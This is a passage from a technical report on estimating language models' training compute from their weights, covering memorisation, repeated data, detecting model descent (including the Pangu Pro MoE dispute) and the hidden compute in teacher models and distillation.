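Researchers have had more success with fine-tuning. *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights* (Salama, Kahana and colleagues, 2024) estimated the number of images used to fine-tune an image generator. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional matrices. The norms and singular values of these matrices depend on the size of the dataset.

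Salama and colleagues fine-tuned more than 2,000 models on datasets of known size and trained a classifier to predict the size from the singular values. The lowest average error was 0.36 images, for datasets of at most six images.

This is easier than estimating a pretraining token count for three reasons. A LoRA file contains only the changes made by fine-tuning, so the effects of pretraining are already excluded. Fine-tuning runs are also short, which leaves less time for the traces of early updates to fade. Most importantly, researchers can produce thousands of examples with known answers. A comparable collection for pretraining would need many large models trained on different numbers of tokens with otherwise similar settings, and each would take far more compute than a fine-tuning run.

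When a developer publishes a model both before and after fine-tuning, an outsider can subtract one set of weights from the other. In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) used this difference to search a large collection of text for examples that would have a similar effect to the original fine-tuning data. They chose examples whose combined training updates pointed in the same direction as the difference. On a news classification task, a model trained on the chosen examples was right 80% of the time, compared with 66% for randomly chosen examples and 88% for the original data.

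This method does not recover the size of the dataset either. The original fine-tuning sets had 10,000 examples, and the researchers decided in advance to select 1,000. They also assumed that the outsider knows the optimiser and the number of training steps. For pretraining, the number of steps is one of the unknowns, and the initial weights are random numbers that developers rarely publish.

### What memorised text can show

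A model can't memorise text it has never seen, so the amount it has memorised gives a minimum for the amount of training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris et al., 2025) measured the maximum a model can store by training models on random sequences. These contain no general patterns to learn, so any prediction better than chance had to come from memory. As the dataset grew, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

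At that rate, Llama 3 8B could store about 29 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Its 15 trillion training tokens correspond to roughly 59,000 gigabytes of English text. At a loss of about 2 nats per token, each token contains about 2.9 bits that the model can't otherwise predict, so 29 billion bits would correspond to about 10 billion fully memorised tokens. If an outsider could show that the model's memory was full, they could conclude only that it had seen at least 10 billion tokens, about 1/1,500 of the actual number.

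Once the model is full, more training data would not raise this minimum. Morris's team found that when the data exceeds a model's capacity, the model memorises less of each text and relies more on general patterns. Measuring how much a model has memorised also requires the training texts, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

Memorised text can reveal more about a model's size than about how long it trained. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tested how well models complete passages from 37 widely copied texts, such as *Hamlet* and the Bible, and found that larger models did better. Nikolić combined each model's scores into a single number and fitted a curve relating that number to parameter count, using 19 dense models. When Nikolić left each model out of the fit in turn, the curve predicted its size to within a factor of two.

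An outsider with the weights knows N, but if a model recites more than its size would suggest, that isn't reliable evidence that it trained for longer. The method works because size affects the scores much more than training duration does, and Nikolić treats duration as one of many sources of noise. The accurate size estimates suggest that duration made little difference among these models. Even if an outsider subtracted the effect of size, the remainder would also reflect the training data, the architecture and later fine-tuning.

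The results for mixture-of-experts models show how large these other effects can be. Kimi K2.5 and MiMo-V2-Pro each have about a trillion parameters, but the curve for dense models gives 667 billion for Kimi K2.5 and 198 billion for MiMo-V2-Pro. The difference between the two estimates could come from the number of active parameters, the data, the length of training or a combination of these.

Nikolić points out that if models had similar sizes but very different training durations, the combined score might reflect duration instead. Researchers could try to build a test of duration from models of one size with known token counts, but they would need different texts, because famous works occur many times in any large web collection and a model may know them well long before training ends. A model would have more left to learn from rarer texts, but researchers could not assume that every developer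 had included them equally often.

### Repeated data

Because D includes repeats, the number of unique tokens can be far smaller. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include an example, "Model G", with 2.6 billion parameters and 61 billion tokens of training data. The developer trained it for 164 epochs, or about 10 trillion tokens in all:

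6 × (2.6 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission gives 1.5×10^23. Using only the 61 billion unique tokens would give 9.5×10^20 FLOP, which is 164 times too low.

In the 6ND rule, D must include every pass over repeated data because each pass takes the same amount of computation. The weights have changed since the model last processed a passage, so the computer can't reuse the earlier results.

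The benefit of repeated text does decline. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters and 900 billion tokens, to measure how much. They express repeated data as an equivalent amount of new data:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−(epochs − 1)/R))]

Here U is the number of unique tokens and R is a fitted constant of about 15.4. At first, each repetition is worth almost as much as the same amount of new text, but no matter how often the data is repeated, its total value can't exceed that of about 16.4U unique tokens.

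| Epochs | Effective tokens, as a multiple of unique tokens | Effective tokens, as a share of tokens processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 15 | 10.2 | 68% |
| 40 | 15.2 | 38% |
| 164 | 16.4 | 10% |

We therefore can't tell from the loss whether a model trained on new data or repeated the same data for a few epochs. If an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens by making four passes over 3.75 trillion, its data would be equivalent to about 14 trillion new tokens. Under the refitted loss formula from Besiroglu's team, its loss would be 0.0008 nats higher than with entirely new data. Even fifteen passes over one trillion tokens would raise the loss by only 0.005 nats. Differences between developers' data and training methods change the loss by more than that.

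The error becomes serious when a model trains for many epochs. By this formula, Model G's 10 trillion tokens lowered the loss about as much as 1 trillion new ones would have. Someone who estimated D from the loss without knowing about the repetition would get about a tenth of the true token count, and so about a tenth of the true compute.

An outsider can't simply correct for repetition, because the constant R depends on the training settings and the type of model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) found that with the usual settings, the loss eventually rises as a model makes more passes over a small dataset, which Muennighoff's formula does not allow for. A weight decay about 30 times the usual value prevented much of this rise and made more passes worthwhile. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai and colleagues,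 2025) found that for language models that learn to fill in masked words anywhere in a text, repeated data remained almost as useful as new data for about 100 epochs.

The quantisation gauge has not been tested on repeated data. Pythia's developers trained the models for more than one epoch, but Ouyang's team left out the later checkpoints to keep repeated text from affecting the results.

Memorisation is a more direct clue. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models are more likely to reproduce a passage the more often it occurs in their training data. A model that can reproduce many obscure documents was probably trained on them several times. But web collections contain many copies of the same text, and developers often repeat their best sources more than the rest. Without the dataset, an outsider can't tell whether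 the model was trained on ten copies of a document in one epoch or one copy in each of ten epochs.

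## Can the weights show that a model was built from another model?

The weights can often show this if the other model's weights are available for comparison. Many developers start from an existing model instead of random numbers, so the new model benefits from compute that its own token count doesn't reflect. Researchers have detected this reuse even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. The comparison shows that two models share an origin, but not how much compute went into the older one.

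### How a model inherits compute

Llemma, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, was built from Meta's Code Llama, which was itself built from Llama 2 7B. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) reports that Llemma was trained on 750 billion tokens beyond Llama 2's 2 trillion. By the 6ND rule, training took 3.2×10^22 FLOP for the later tokens and 8.4×10^22 for Llama 2's. Someone who counted only the later tokens would report 27% of the total compute. The EU AI Act's compute figure includes the compute used to train Llama 2.

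Developers can also change the architecture on the way, which makes the descent less obvious.

| Route | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Trains an existing model on more text | Llama 2 7B → Code Llama → Llemma |
| Pruning | Removes layers or hidden units, then trains the rest | Llama 3.1 8B → Llama 3.2 1B and 3B |
| Upcycling | Turns a dense model into a mixture of experts, then trains it further | Qwen1.5-1.8B → Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B |
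| Depth up-scaling | Stacks copies of a model's layers into a deeper model | Mistral 7B → SOLAR 10.7B |
| Splicing | Combines layers from an existing model with new ones | Mistral 7B → StripedHyena-Nous-7B |
| Merging | Averages the weights of models with the same architecture | Checkpoints of Llama 3.1 405B |

Pruning can cause the largest errors. The 8-billion-parameter Llama took about 7.2×10^23 FLOP to train, and a 1-billion-parameter model would have to train on 120 trillion tokens to use as much. Scaling down the parent's compute in proportion to the parameters kept would be arbitrary, because the discarded parameters helped shape the remaining ones during training. Merging, by contrast, can lead to overcounting. If the merged models share a parent, the total should include the parent's compute only once, plus the later training of each branch.

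### Testing for separate starting points

Zhu and colleagues test the null hypothesis that two models started from separate random initialisations. Because they treat only the starting weights as random, two separately initialised models count as independent even if they were trained on the same data or one learned from the other's outputs.

One test relies on the order of the hidden units in each feed-forward network. These units are the intermediate values the network calculates for a token, and Llama 3 8B has 14,336 of them per layer. Swapping two units together with their weights doesn't change the model's output. Random initialisation makes every order equally likely, and common optimisers such as Adam treat all units alike, so if two models were initialised separately, unit 17 in one should be no more similar to unit 17 in the other than to any other unit there. A model that started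 from existing weights normally keeps their order.

The researchers take a matrix with one row per hidden unit from the same layer of both models. They calculate the cosine similarity of every row in one with every row in the other, and find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They then compare this pairing with the original order using Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 × Σ(i − π(i))² / (h × (h² − 1))

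Here h is the number of units, and π(i) is the unit in the second model paired with unit i in the first. If every unit is paired with its counterpart, r is 1. For independent models, every pairing is equally likely, so r is close to zero. With 14,336 units, the standard deviation of r for independent models is 0.008, so a value of 0.05 would be six standard deviations from zero. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed r by chance, and the researchers combine the p-values of all layers into one.

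Under the null hypothesis these p-values are exact, so the threshold sets the false-alarm rate, and a threshold of 0.001 wrongly flags one independent pair in a thousand. To check how often the test misses real descent, Zhu and colleagues applied it to all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It detected all 69 related pairs, including those with Llemma. For Llama 2 and four of its descendants, the p-values were below 10^-307, about the smallest number that standard 64-bit arithmetic handles. Many of the 69 pairs involve the same few models, so the result doesn't rule out occasional misses among other models.

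The researchers also trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same dataset, but with different starting weights and data order. The test showed no relationship between the models at any of four checkpoints up to 18 billion tokens. This is a short training run, but the finding supports the claim that shared data alone doesn't produce a positive result.

A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could shuffle its hidden units after training, which would defeat the test without changing the model's output. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version of the test for feed-forward networks with two parallel input matrices, which most current models have. Any shuffle has to move the rows of both matrices in the same way, or the model breaks. The researchers pair each unit in one model with a unit in the other, first using one matrix's outputs and then the other's, and check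 whether the two pairings agree. In related models, both pairings recover the same shuffle.

This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its values for the 141 independent pairs were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. Its values for all the related pairs were again below 10^-307. The researchers then took a Llama 2 descendant and replaced its feed-forward networks, one at a time, with networks twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the originals. The test still detected the relationship.

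Because the second version can compare any layer with any other, it can also trace pruning. Meta started the two small Llama 3.2 models from layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and Zhu and colleagues identified which ones. The 8,192 hidden units remaining in the 3B model's first layer came from all over the original 14,336.

### Comparing the embeddings

Ruichong Zhang (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Instant Review*, starts from the embedding matrices instead. For the tokens that two models have in common, the method finds the rotation that best turns one model's embeddings into the other's. If one model descends from the other, this rotation is close to a simple reordering of the embedding's n dimensions. The score T measures how close, up to a maximum of n, and gives an approximate upper limit for the p-value:

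ln p ≤ ln(n!) − T²/2

The term ln(n!) corrects for having searched through every possible reordering.

To test whether the method still works after a change of tokeniser, Zhang discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 dimensions, and trained new ones with a different tokeniser. At this width, the formula gives evidence of descent only when T exceeds about 102. T was 94.5 after 1.6 billion tokens, so the test found no evidence of descent. After 3.3 billion tokens T was 180, which gives a p-value of 10^-4750. The layers Zhang kept apparently forced the new embeddings back into the old arrangement.

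Adding noise didn't hide descent either. Random noise as large as the embeddings lowered two models' MMLU scores almost to guessing level, but T stayed above 99% of its maximum. Zhang also recovered the construction of SOLAR 10.7B, which consists of the first 24 layers of Mistral 7B followed by its last 24.

In one control experiment, Zhang trained four models with 291 million parameters, using two random seeds and two datasets. Only models with the same seed matched, even when their training data differed. Two models can therefore match merely because their training began from the same random numbers, which take almost no compute to generate. This is most plausible for models from the same developer. Zhang notes, for example, that Alibaba's technical report doesn't make clear whether Qwen2.5-7B continues the training of Qwen2-7B.

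### From pairs of models to family trees

Neither test shows whether model B came from model A, A came from B, or both came from a third model. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) defines the harder task of sorting a collection of models into trees and identifying each model's parent from the weights alone. It assumes that all models in a tree have the same architecture, so a pruned or upcycled model would appear in a separate tree from its parent, and a compute estimate based on that tree would miss what the model inherited.

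Other methods group models into families by their behaviour. *AttnDiff* (2026) measures how a model's attention shifts when a text contains a contradiction, and finds that the shifts are similar in models of the same lineage. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares the probabilities with which models give different one-token answers, so it doesn't need the weights. It places Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek-V3 base, closest to three DeepSeek models. But it places NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a documented descendant of Llama, closer to Qwen models than to any Llama, because heavy post-training had changed its answers too much. Zhu and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared output probabilities. Code Llama differed more from its parent, Llama 2, than two independently trained models did.

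### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later a group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of upcycling the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B.

*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) uses a much simpler statistic than the tests above. For each layer, the researchers calculate the standard deviation of all the numbers in each of the four types of attention matrix, which gives four curves across the layers. They rescale every curve to the same mean and spread, then calculate the correlation between the two models' curves.

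| Attention matrix | Correlation between Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|
| Query | 0.867 |
| Key | 0.928 |
| Value | 0.939 |
| Output | 0.973 |
| Average | 0.927 |

Among twelve models from several families, most correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also found similar curves for the two models' feed-forward networks. Zhang Xinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost that the accusers also cited a line in Huawei's code: "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group".

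Reuters reported in *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025) that Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on 5 July that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models". The lab acknowledged using other developers' open-source code and said it had followed the licences, which would explain the copyright line. Code can be reused without the weights. The Decoder reported in *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* that HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Amanda Liang reported in *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal* that a whistleblower had also come forward.

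The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it is weak proof. Pangu Pro MoE has 48 layers, so each curve has only 48 points, while a single matrix has millions of weights. If neighbouring layers have similar values, even fewer of those points are effectively independent, and two curves that merely rise and fall at similar depths will correlate strongly. Yoon and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for their method. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so there is no clear threshold even among known relatives, and 0.927 is only slightly above the top of that range.

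The method's validation is also limited. Yoon and colleagues checked it on three fine-tuned models, and fine-tuning usually changes weights little. They had only one documented case of upcycling, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. Ruichong Zhang compared the embedding test with four other methods, including Yoon's statistic, on LeaFBench, a benchmark for detecting copied models. The embedding test was the first method to classify every case correctly.

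Inferring descent from similar curves is also in tension with research on weight norms. If a matrix's entries average about zero, their standard deviation is the norm divided by a constant. Kosson and colleagues' work suggests that the norm settles at a level set by the learning rate and weight decay, whatever its starting value. Huawei reports 13 trillion tokens of pretraining, probably enough for most of any inherited difference in norm to fade. Similar curves could then come from similar training methods, or from descent if the inherited weights keep steering the layers towards the same pattern. The statistic can't distinguish between these two explanations.

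A comparison of individual weights would be far stronger evidence, and both models are public. Ruichong Zhang included Pangu Pro MoE among 25 models in a further test, but listed it only as a model "of unclear origin".

If the accusation is true, counting Qwen2.5-14B's training would roughly double the model's compute. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025), Huawei's technical report, gives 16.5 billion active parameters, so training on 13 trillion tokens took about 1.3×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule. If Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-14B on the full 18 trillion tokens it describes for the family, that took another 1.5×10^24 FLOP. The total of 2.8×10^24 FLOP would still be well below the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

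### What a result means for a compute estimate

A positive result from a test on individual weights is strong evidence that two models share starting weights. Release dates and documentation can help show which came first and whether they share more than a random seed. To add the inherited compute, an outsider still needs the parent's token count, which the developer may not have published, as with Qwen3.8-27B. The new model may also have started from an intermediate checkpoint, and so have inherited less compute than the published parent used.

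A negative result applies only to the models compared. The developer may still have started from an internal model that nobody outside the company has seen, rather than from random weights. In that case, no comparison with public weights can reveal this, and the compute calculated from the model's own training tokens is only a minimum for the total.

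## How much compute is hidden in teacher models and synthetic data?

A model can also benefit from another model's training without inheriting any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. An estimate based on the student's parameters and training tokens leaves out the compute used to train the teacher and to run it to generate or process the training text.

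### Two kinds of distillation

In ordinary pretraining, the model learns from the one token that comes next in the text. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole probability distribution for the next token. If the next word in the text is "mat", the teacher might give "mat" a probability of 40%, "floor" 25% and "sofa" 10%, which contains more information than the single word. The developer needs the teacher's logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its probabilities, and the two models normally need the same tokeniser.

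In the second form, the teacher generates text and the student trains on it like any other text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that "distillation" is strictly the wrong word for this, but most people now use it. This form works with any tokeniser, even through a public interface that returns only text. The teacher may generate answers, worked solutions or new versions of web pages, all of which are synthetic data.

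### What a teacher costs

A teacher doesn't learn while it teaches, so it needs no backward pass and costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token, compared with 6 for the student. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) adds the two:

C ≈ 6 × N(student) × D + 2 × N(teacher) × D

Dividing the second term by the first gives N(teacher) ÷ 3N(student), so the teacher uses more compute than the student once it is over three times the student's size. Training an 8-billion-parameter student on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8×10^22 FLOP. If a 70-billion-parameter teacher supplies the distributions, its passes take another 1.4×10^23 FLOP. An outsider who knew the student's token count and applied the 6ND rule would miss about three quarters of the total.

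The ratio changes if the developer stores the teacher's outputs and the student trains on them for several epochs, because the teacher does its work only once. It changes in the other direction if the developer throws some of the outputs away. With E epochs and a share k of the teacher's tokens kept,

teacher's cost ÷ student's cost ≈ N(teacher) ÷ (3 × N(student) × E × k)

If the student trains for one epoch and the developer keeps a tenth of the tokens the teacher generates, even a teacher with 30% of the student's parameters uses as much compute to generate the data as the student uses in training.

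*When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) adds a third term for on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the text and the teacher scores it. Generating the text takes another 2 FLOP per student parameter per token. The paper also counts prompt tokens, since a model has to process them even if the student isn't trained to predict them.

These formulas leave out the compute used to train the teacher. Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama took about 6.3×10^24 FLOP to train, 130 times as much as the student in the example. But a teacher can serve any number of students, as well as ordinary users, so adding its full training compute to each student's total would count the same operations repeatedly. The teacher's training compute is therefore best reported separately from the compute these formulas cover. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act also treat the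 two differently.

### Model H and Llama 3.2 1B

The guidelines contain an example that shows how far estimates for a distilled model can diverge. "Model H" is an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The Commission assumes a utilisation of 50%:

370,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 FLOP per second × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The guidelines give 6.5×10^23. The description matches Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, a model card that lists 370,000 H100-hours, 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion pretraining tokens. With those numbers, the 6ND rule gives only a tenth as much:

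6 × (1.23 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^12) ≈ 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP

Meta made the model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, then trained it using logits from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as targets. Either step could in principle explain the gap.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model took about 7.2×10^23 FLOP, close to the missing amount. But the 370,000 hours can't include that training, because Meta's first 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 alone took 1.3 million hours. Gradual pruning, in which early tokens pass through a larger network, wouldn't be enough either, because using 6.5×10^23 FLOP on 9 trillion tokens would require an average of 12 billion parameters, more than the model Meta started from had.

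If both teachers had processed all 9 trillion tokens, they would have used 1.4×10^24 FLOP, 21 times the student's own training. However, Meta separately lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating logits for the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models together. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 3.1×10^23 FLOP in that time. The smaller teacher could have processed the whole dataset at a utilisation of 47%. The larger one could have processed at most 2.2 trillion tokens, or 4.4 trillion in 8-bit format, so Meta must have used it on less than half of the data.

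At 50% utilisation, those 86,000 hours amount to about 1.5×10^23 FLOP. This is more than twice what the 6ND rule gives for the 1-billion-parameter student, although both students may have used the same logits. Meta lists these hours separately, so they don't explain why the other figure, 370,000 hours, is so high.

That leaves low utilisation. The card's figures for the two students allow a comparison.

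| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.23 billion | 3.21 billion |
| Training compute by the 6ND rule (FLOP) | 6.6×10^22 | 1.7×10^23 |
| H100-hours | 370,000 | 460,000 |
| Compute at full chip speed (FLOP) | 1.3×10^24 | 1.6×10^24 |
| Implied utilisation | 5% | 11% |

Attention accounts for a little of the gap. If Meta trained on 8,192-token passages, including attention's compute raises the smaller model's utilisation to about 7%.

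The larger model took 2.6 times as much compute but only 24% more hours. The extra 1.1×10^23 FLOP and 90,000 hours imply a utilisation of 33%, which is normal for a large training run. This suggests that roughly 310,000 hours of each model's total had little to do with its size. Part of that time may have gone into post-training, which the token count excludes. The chips may also have spent time waiting for stored logits. Storing all 128,256 two-byte scores for each of 9 trillion tokens would take 2.3 exabytes, so a developer has to either store scores for only the most probable tokens or run the teacher during training. If Meta ran a teacher during training without listing the time separately, that would also add about the same number of hours to both models. Two models are too few to tell which of these explanations is right.

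The Commission assumes 50% utilisation, so its figure is probably several times too high for the student's own training. The difference matters because the Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and its figure is above that threshold while the lower estimate is below it.

### When distillation saves compute

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) measured how a student model's loss depends on its teacher. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. In one set of experiments, six teachers each taught students of many sizes. In another, students of four sizes learned from teachers trained with the same compute but different balances of parameters and tokens. The students learned only from the teachers' probability distributions. The formula fitted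 to these results predicted students' losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

Whether distillation saved compute depended on which of the teacher's costs the researchers counted.

| Costs counted | When this applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | Stored logits are available, or the costs are spread over many uses | Distillation is better up to a certain budget |
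| Student's training and teacher's passes | The teacher already exists | Distillation is better up to a certain budget |
| Student's training and teacher's training | The developer trains a teacher and reuses its logits | Ordinary training is better |
| All three | The developer trains a teacher for one student | Ordinary training is better |

Distillation is better than training directly on text only up to a certain budget, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that budget, the student does at least as well by learning directly from text. A developer who wants only one model and has no teacher is therefore better off training it directly. Distillation makes sense for a company that already has a large model or wants to produce a family of models.

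Busbridge and colleagues also calculated how to divide compute when the total includes training the student, running the teacher, and training the teacher. With a total of 10^25 FLOP or more and a student of up to about 3 billion parameters, roughly half should go to training the student and half to running the teacher, with much less for training the teacher. For a student above 10 billion parameters, each of the three should get about a third. If a developer followed this advice, a 6ND estimate based on the student would include only about a half or a third of the total.

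The student's loss doesn't reveal how much compute the teacher used, because the teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's loss. For example, under the refitted loss formula, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as a compute-optimal model with 34 billion parameters, so the two should be equally good teachers. But the smaller model took more than five times as much compute to train, while the larger one uses about four times as much per token when teaching.

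Improving the teacher beyond a certain point can make the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap. A weak student may therefore have had a teacher trained with a lot of compute.

All these results concern loss on one kind of text, and the evidence from larger models is mixed. Busbridge and colleagues note that distillation improved Google's Gemma models and NVIDIA's Minitron, among others, but that another team found it worse than ordinary pretraining.

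### Released students and their teachers

Some of the largest amounts of teacher compute come from distillation during pretraining. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick (17 billion active parameters) as a student of Behemoth (288 billion active parameters). Maverick's model card lists about 22 trillion training tokens. The table compares Maverick with two of the models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1, assuming that the teacher processed each token once and the student trained for one epoch.

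| Student | Teacher | Tokens | Student's training (FLOP) | Teacher's passes (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Behemoth | 22 trillion | 2.2×10^24 | up to 1.3×10^25 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 billion | 7.7×10^20 | 3.0×10^20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 billion | 3.6×10^19 | 3.0×10^20 |

Behemoth's forward passes could have taken nearly six times as much compute as Maverick's own training, and would alone exceed 10^25 FLOP. The extra compute was probably much lower, because Meta used codistillation. Epoch AI explains that in codistillation the smaller model trains alongside a larger one that is still learning. The larger model has to make a forward pass over the text for its own training anyway, and the student can use the same results. Whether those passes count toward Behemoth, Maverick or both depends on the accounting. An outsider with Maverick's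 weights couldn't have calculated the compute for those passes without Meta's announcement, because the weights don't contain the teacher's size.

Distilling R1 into its students took little compute. Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek used 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or 4 billion tokens. Pretraining Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for one student, took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, so generating the examples and training on them once added about 0.03%. Yet the resulting model scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. DeepSeek used the same examples for several students, so a total for the family should count the compute for generating them only once.

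When a student model is distilled from R1, nearly all the hidden compute is in R1's own training, which Epoch AI estimates at 4×10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI found that distillation from R1 reduced the pretraining compute needed to reach a given score by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions, and by several orders of magnitude on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Estimating a student's compute from such scores would therefore give a figure far too high for the student's own training. Across a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, though it describes the evidence as patchy.

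Alibaba used on-policy distillation for its smaller Qwen3 models. According to the Qwen3 technical report, this stage took 1,800 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, a tenth of what reinforcement learning took in a comparison run. Even if the chips were H100s running at full speed, that would be 6.4×10^21 FLOP, or 0.4% of the model's pretraining compute.

### Rewritten text and discarded samples

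Synthetic data can take far more compute when it makes up a large share of the pretraining text. DatologyAI's *UberWeb: Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* describes a process that includes "synthetic rephrasing", in which a model rewrites existing web text. The dataset supplied part of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Trinity Large, which has 13 billion active parameters.

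If half of Trinity's training tokens were rewritten text of the same length as the originals, the rewriting model would have read 8.5 trillion tokens and written another 8.5 trillion. A model with 8 billion parameters would have used 2.7×10^23 FLOP to do this, a fifth of the 1.3×10^24 that the 6ND rule gives for Trinity's own training. A model with 70 billion parameters would have used 2.4×10^24, almost twice as much as Trinity's training.

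DatologyAI reports that its 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, trained on a trillion tokens of this dataset, needed 4 to 10 times less training compute than strong public models. Its compute figures equal 6ND for the trained models, so they exclude the compute used for the rewriting. Excluding it is reasonable if many models share the dataset, but it understates the compute behind a model that is the only one to use it.

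Developers also generate text that they never train on. In the post-training of Llama 3.2, for example, Meta used rejection sampling, which means generating several answers to each prompt and keeping only the best. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, and the Commission counts the compute for all 100.

The effect of discarding generated text depends on the scale of generation. If DeepSeek had discarded nine out of ten examples, R1's passes would still have taken less than 0.1% of the compute used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. If half of the rewritten pages in the Trinity example had failed a quality check, the smaller rewriting model's compute would rise from a fifth to two fifths of Trinity's training compute. Even someone with the complete training dataset couldn't calculate the compute spent on discarded text, because that text isn't in the dataset.

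Generating text also makes GPU-hours harder to interpret, because utilisation is much lower when a model generates one token at a time than in training. If a developer reports one total for training and generation, applying the usual training utilisation to all the hours will overstate the compute.

### Distillation from another company's model

When a developer trains a student model on text collected from a competitor's model through its public interface, the competitor's chips generate that text. Neither a 6ND estimate for the student nor the developer's own GPU-hours include that compute.

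In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) says they generated more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic calls distillation itself legitimate and widely used, but objects to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions. In June it accused Alibaba as well. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, reports that Alibaba hadn't responded to a request for comment. It quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the accusation was meant to hold back Chinese technology. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its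 Claude models* reports that Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba.

That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) also accused these four companies, along with StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models. In their joint cybersecurity advisory, the agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese firms. On 30 September, OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

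Epoch AI assumes about 10,000 tokens per exchange, which would put Alibaba's alleged total at 1.5 trillion tokens. Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's size, but a model with 100 billion active parameters would need roughly 3×10^23 FLOP to process that many. The same assumptions give roughly 2×10^22 FLOP for the 10 million or more exchanges attributed to MiniMax. If these numbers are right, both amounts are small next to the compute used to pretrain a large model. The competitor probably used much more compute to train the teacher, but that amount is also undisclosed.

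The accusers are competitors of the accused companies or agencies of a rival government, and outsiders can't inspect the request logs. The logs can show that an account requested a lot of text, but not how much of it the developer used for training. The models themselves might provide independent evidence.

### Can a student's weights or outputs reveal its teacher?

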